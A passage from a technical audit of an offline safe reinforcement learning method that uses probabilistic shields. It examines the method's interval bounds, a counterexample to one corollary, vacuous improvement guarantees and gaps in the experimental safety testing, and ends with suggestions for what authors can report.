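This exception may well be the usual case for small logs. The Random MDPs benchmark has 50 states, 4 actions and 4 successors per action, so the union bound covers 800 transitions. With δ = 0.1, the margin η falls below 0.2 only after 121 recorded uses of an action. Until then, an action that could lead straight to a trap cannot be θ-safe at θ = 0.2, even if no recorded use ended in one. Galesloot and colleagues report that shielding helps most on small logs, where the program is most likely to use the fallback. They do not report how often it did so, so it is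 unclear how much of the benefit the theorem covers.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with two of the same authors, supports this suspicion. It uses the same kind of shield while the program is still collecting data, and it reports the fallback rate. Before the first model update, the cautious version of the shield relied mainly on the fallback. On four of the five tasks, most versions soon needed it less, but the version with Hoeffding intervals, the type used in the offline paper, sometimes never became precise enough. On the fifth task, avoiding a collision between aircraft, the default shield mostly used the fallback, and the final policies had a violation probability of about 8%, above the 5% threshold. These figures do not carry over directly to the offline paper, because the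 later paper's default intervals have no guarantee and its shield looks only 100 steps ahead.

The other main assumption is that the user's graph includes every possible transition. If it lacks the transition from "slow" to "broken", the shield will give that transition probability zero however many machines break. Galesloot and colleagues state this assumption. It is reasonable for a board game, but a hospital would have to list every possible result of every treatment in every state. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also cover unknown graphs, but then they need a known minimum probability for every transition that exists, because without one a finite log is never enough to show that a transition is impossible.

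#### The inequality and its centre

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between the true probability and the observed frequency. The paper centres its intervals on a different number, the most probable value under a Dirichlet prior, which acts like a few imaginary observations of every successor:

(α − 1 + k) / (m(α − 1) + N).

Here k is the number of times the successor occurred in N uses of the action, m is the number of possible successors, and α is the strength of the prior. The prior pulls every estimate towards 1/m, and the margin does not account for this bias.

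A small environment gives a counterexample to the paper's Corollary 1, which states that all the intervals contain the true transition probabilities with probability at least 1−δ. Take one action with four possible successors, all of them final states, and use α = 10, the paper's setting for its Pacman benchmark. Suppose the log contains 36 uses of the action. A successor's estimated probability is then at most 45/72 = 0.625, which it reaches if all 36 uses led to that successor. With δ = 0.1 spread over four transitions, the margin is 0.247, so the interval ends at 0.872 or lower. If the successor's true probability is 0.95, the interval misses it in every possible log of this size, although the corollary allows a miss in at most 10% of logs.

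The error probably matters little at the published settings. On the Random MDPs, where α is 5, the prior shifts the estimate by at most about two thirds of the margin. The shift also tends to be cautious, because an unsafe successor that appeared in fewer than a quarter of the uses gets an estimate above its observed frequency. The counterexample refutes the corollary as printed, but it doesn't show that the shield admitted a dangerous action in any experiment. Centring the interval on k/N fixes this step.

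The printed proof has a gap in its independence argument because it treats the count N(s,a) as fixed. SPIBB's proof has the same gap, and the same repairs apply. The union bound covers the right number of events, one per transition, because the graph determines the list of events before anyone looks at the data.

#### The constants

For Pacman, the threshold is θ = 0.01. The benchmark has 117,649 states and 4 actions, so it has at least 470,596 transitions, and the margin falls below 0.01 only after about 80,300 uses of an action in a given state. No log of realistic size will contain that many uses of every action that could end in a collision with a ghost.

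A tighter interval would require much less data. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Meggendorfer and colleagues recommend for probabilities near 0 or 1, contains the true probabilities that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If no collision occurred, it gives an upper limit of 0.01 after about 1,600 uses, compared with 80,300 for Hoeffding's interval. On the Random MDPs, the number of uses required falls from 121 to 44. Galesloot and colleagues mention that tighter intervals exist but chose Hoeffding's for simplicity.

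The paper also claims probabilistic guarantees of improvement, which it takes from SPIBB. At the published count threshold of 3 for the Random MDPs, SPIBB's formula with δ = 0.1 allows a loss of about 428 V_max. Two policies can differ by at most 2 V_max, so this part of the claim is vacuous.

#### The program and the data

An auditor can check some properties on paper. The shielded baseline's formula gives probabilities that add up to 1, and SPIBB's update never gives a blocked action any probability. Lemma 3 therefore follows from Theorem 1 under the paper's own definition of "θ-safe".

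Other points require checking the code, which the paper links to. An auditor would check how the program centres the intervals and which κ it uses. For Wet Chicken, one table gives κ = 0.05 and another gives κ = 0.5. The difference matters because the larger value would let the fallback admit actions whose probability of reaching the target safely is 0.5 lower than the chosen action's. The paper also gives the Random MDPs 100 states in one place and 50 in three others. The calculations here use 50.

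The program uses the same log to estimate the baseline, build the shield and train the policy. This does not undermine the safety claim. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the worst-case calculation is valid for all actions at once, however the program later chooses among them. It is also valid for all values of the threshold θ at once, so selecting one that worked well on small logs did not weaken the theorem.

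The reuse does matter for the improvement claim. SPIBB's proof requires a log that the baseline itself produced. The shielded baseline produced no log, and it depends on the data through the shield. SPIBB can also end up copying an action that the original baseline never takes. Suppose the original baseline takes a blocked action 80% of the time, a familiar safe action 20% of the time and a second safe action never. The shielded baseline takes the second safe action 40% of the time, and SPIBB will keep that share because the log has no data on that action. The paper does not prove a version of SPIBB's theorem for the shielded baseline, so whether one holds is an open question.

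#### Limiting cases and the experiments

Even with unlimited data, when the intervals shrink to the true probabilities, the shield still admits slow running forever, so the problem with the machine is not statistical. At θ = 0 the shield admits nothing, because the printed rule requires a probability strictly greater than 1. A user who wants no risk would get the fallback everywhere, even where a perfectly safe action exists. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this problem by using "at least" instead.

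The experiments do not test the safety guarantee. Galesloot and colleagues ran each one 1,000 times and judged safety by the sign of the average return, reasoning that only unsafe states carry negative rewards. A negative average does prove that the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a policy can break its safety limit and still have a positive average. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and falling into a hole gives −1, a policy that falls into a hole 30% of the time and otherwise reaches the goal breaks a 20% limit on falls, yet its average return is 0.4, ignoring discounting.

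A direct test would have taken little extra work. The authors know the true transition probabilities of their benchmarks and already use a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly. They could have used it to compute the violation probability of every learned policy. With 1,000 logs per setting, they could also have compared δ with the share of logs whose intervals miss the true values. The better returns on small logs are still good evidence that the shield helps in these four benchmarks.

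### What authors can publish

Most of this audit consisted of reconstructing numbers that the authors could have printed in a few lines. The most useful is the bound's value at each experiment's settings, next to the largest value any policy could reach. If the bound is vacuous, authors can say so and present the method as a heuristic. That doesn't make it a bad method, since several of the best performers in the earlier cases had no theorem.

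A list of departures from the theorem comes next. For the offline shield it might read:

- The theorem limits the risk of each action under the safest continuation, and the experiments deploy a policy that maximises reward.
- The intervals are centred on a prior-weighted estimate, while the inequality applies to the observed frequency.
- In a stated percentage of visited states no action met the threshold, and the program used the fallback.
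- The experiments estimate the baseline, while the improvement theorem requires a known one.

Brorholt and colleagues already publish the fallback rate over time and the exact violation probability of the final policies, two of the things an auditor would want. A reader can tell from these that the aircraft policies exceed the threshold.

Authors can state what they used each part of the log for, how many settings they tried, how they chose among them, and when they stopped collecting data. They can also report the distribution of the counts N(s,a), since nearly every margin depends on it and an average log size doesn't show which actions are rare. Results for individual training runs are better than means, which can hide an unsafe policy.

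Finally, authors can include in the paper the smallest environment in which each assumption fails, and mark where their code enforces each property that the proof uses. They are in the best position to find these environments, and a two-state counterexample lets readers judge much faster whether an assumption is plausible for a hospital or a factory.
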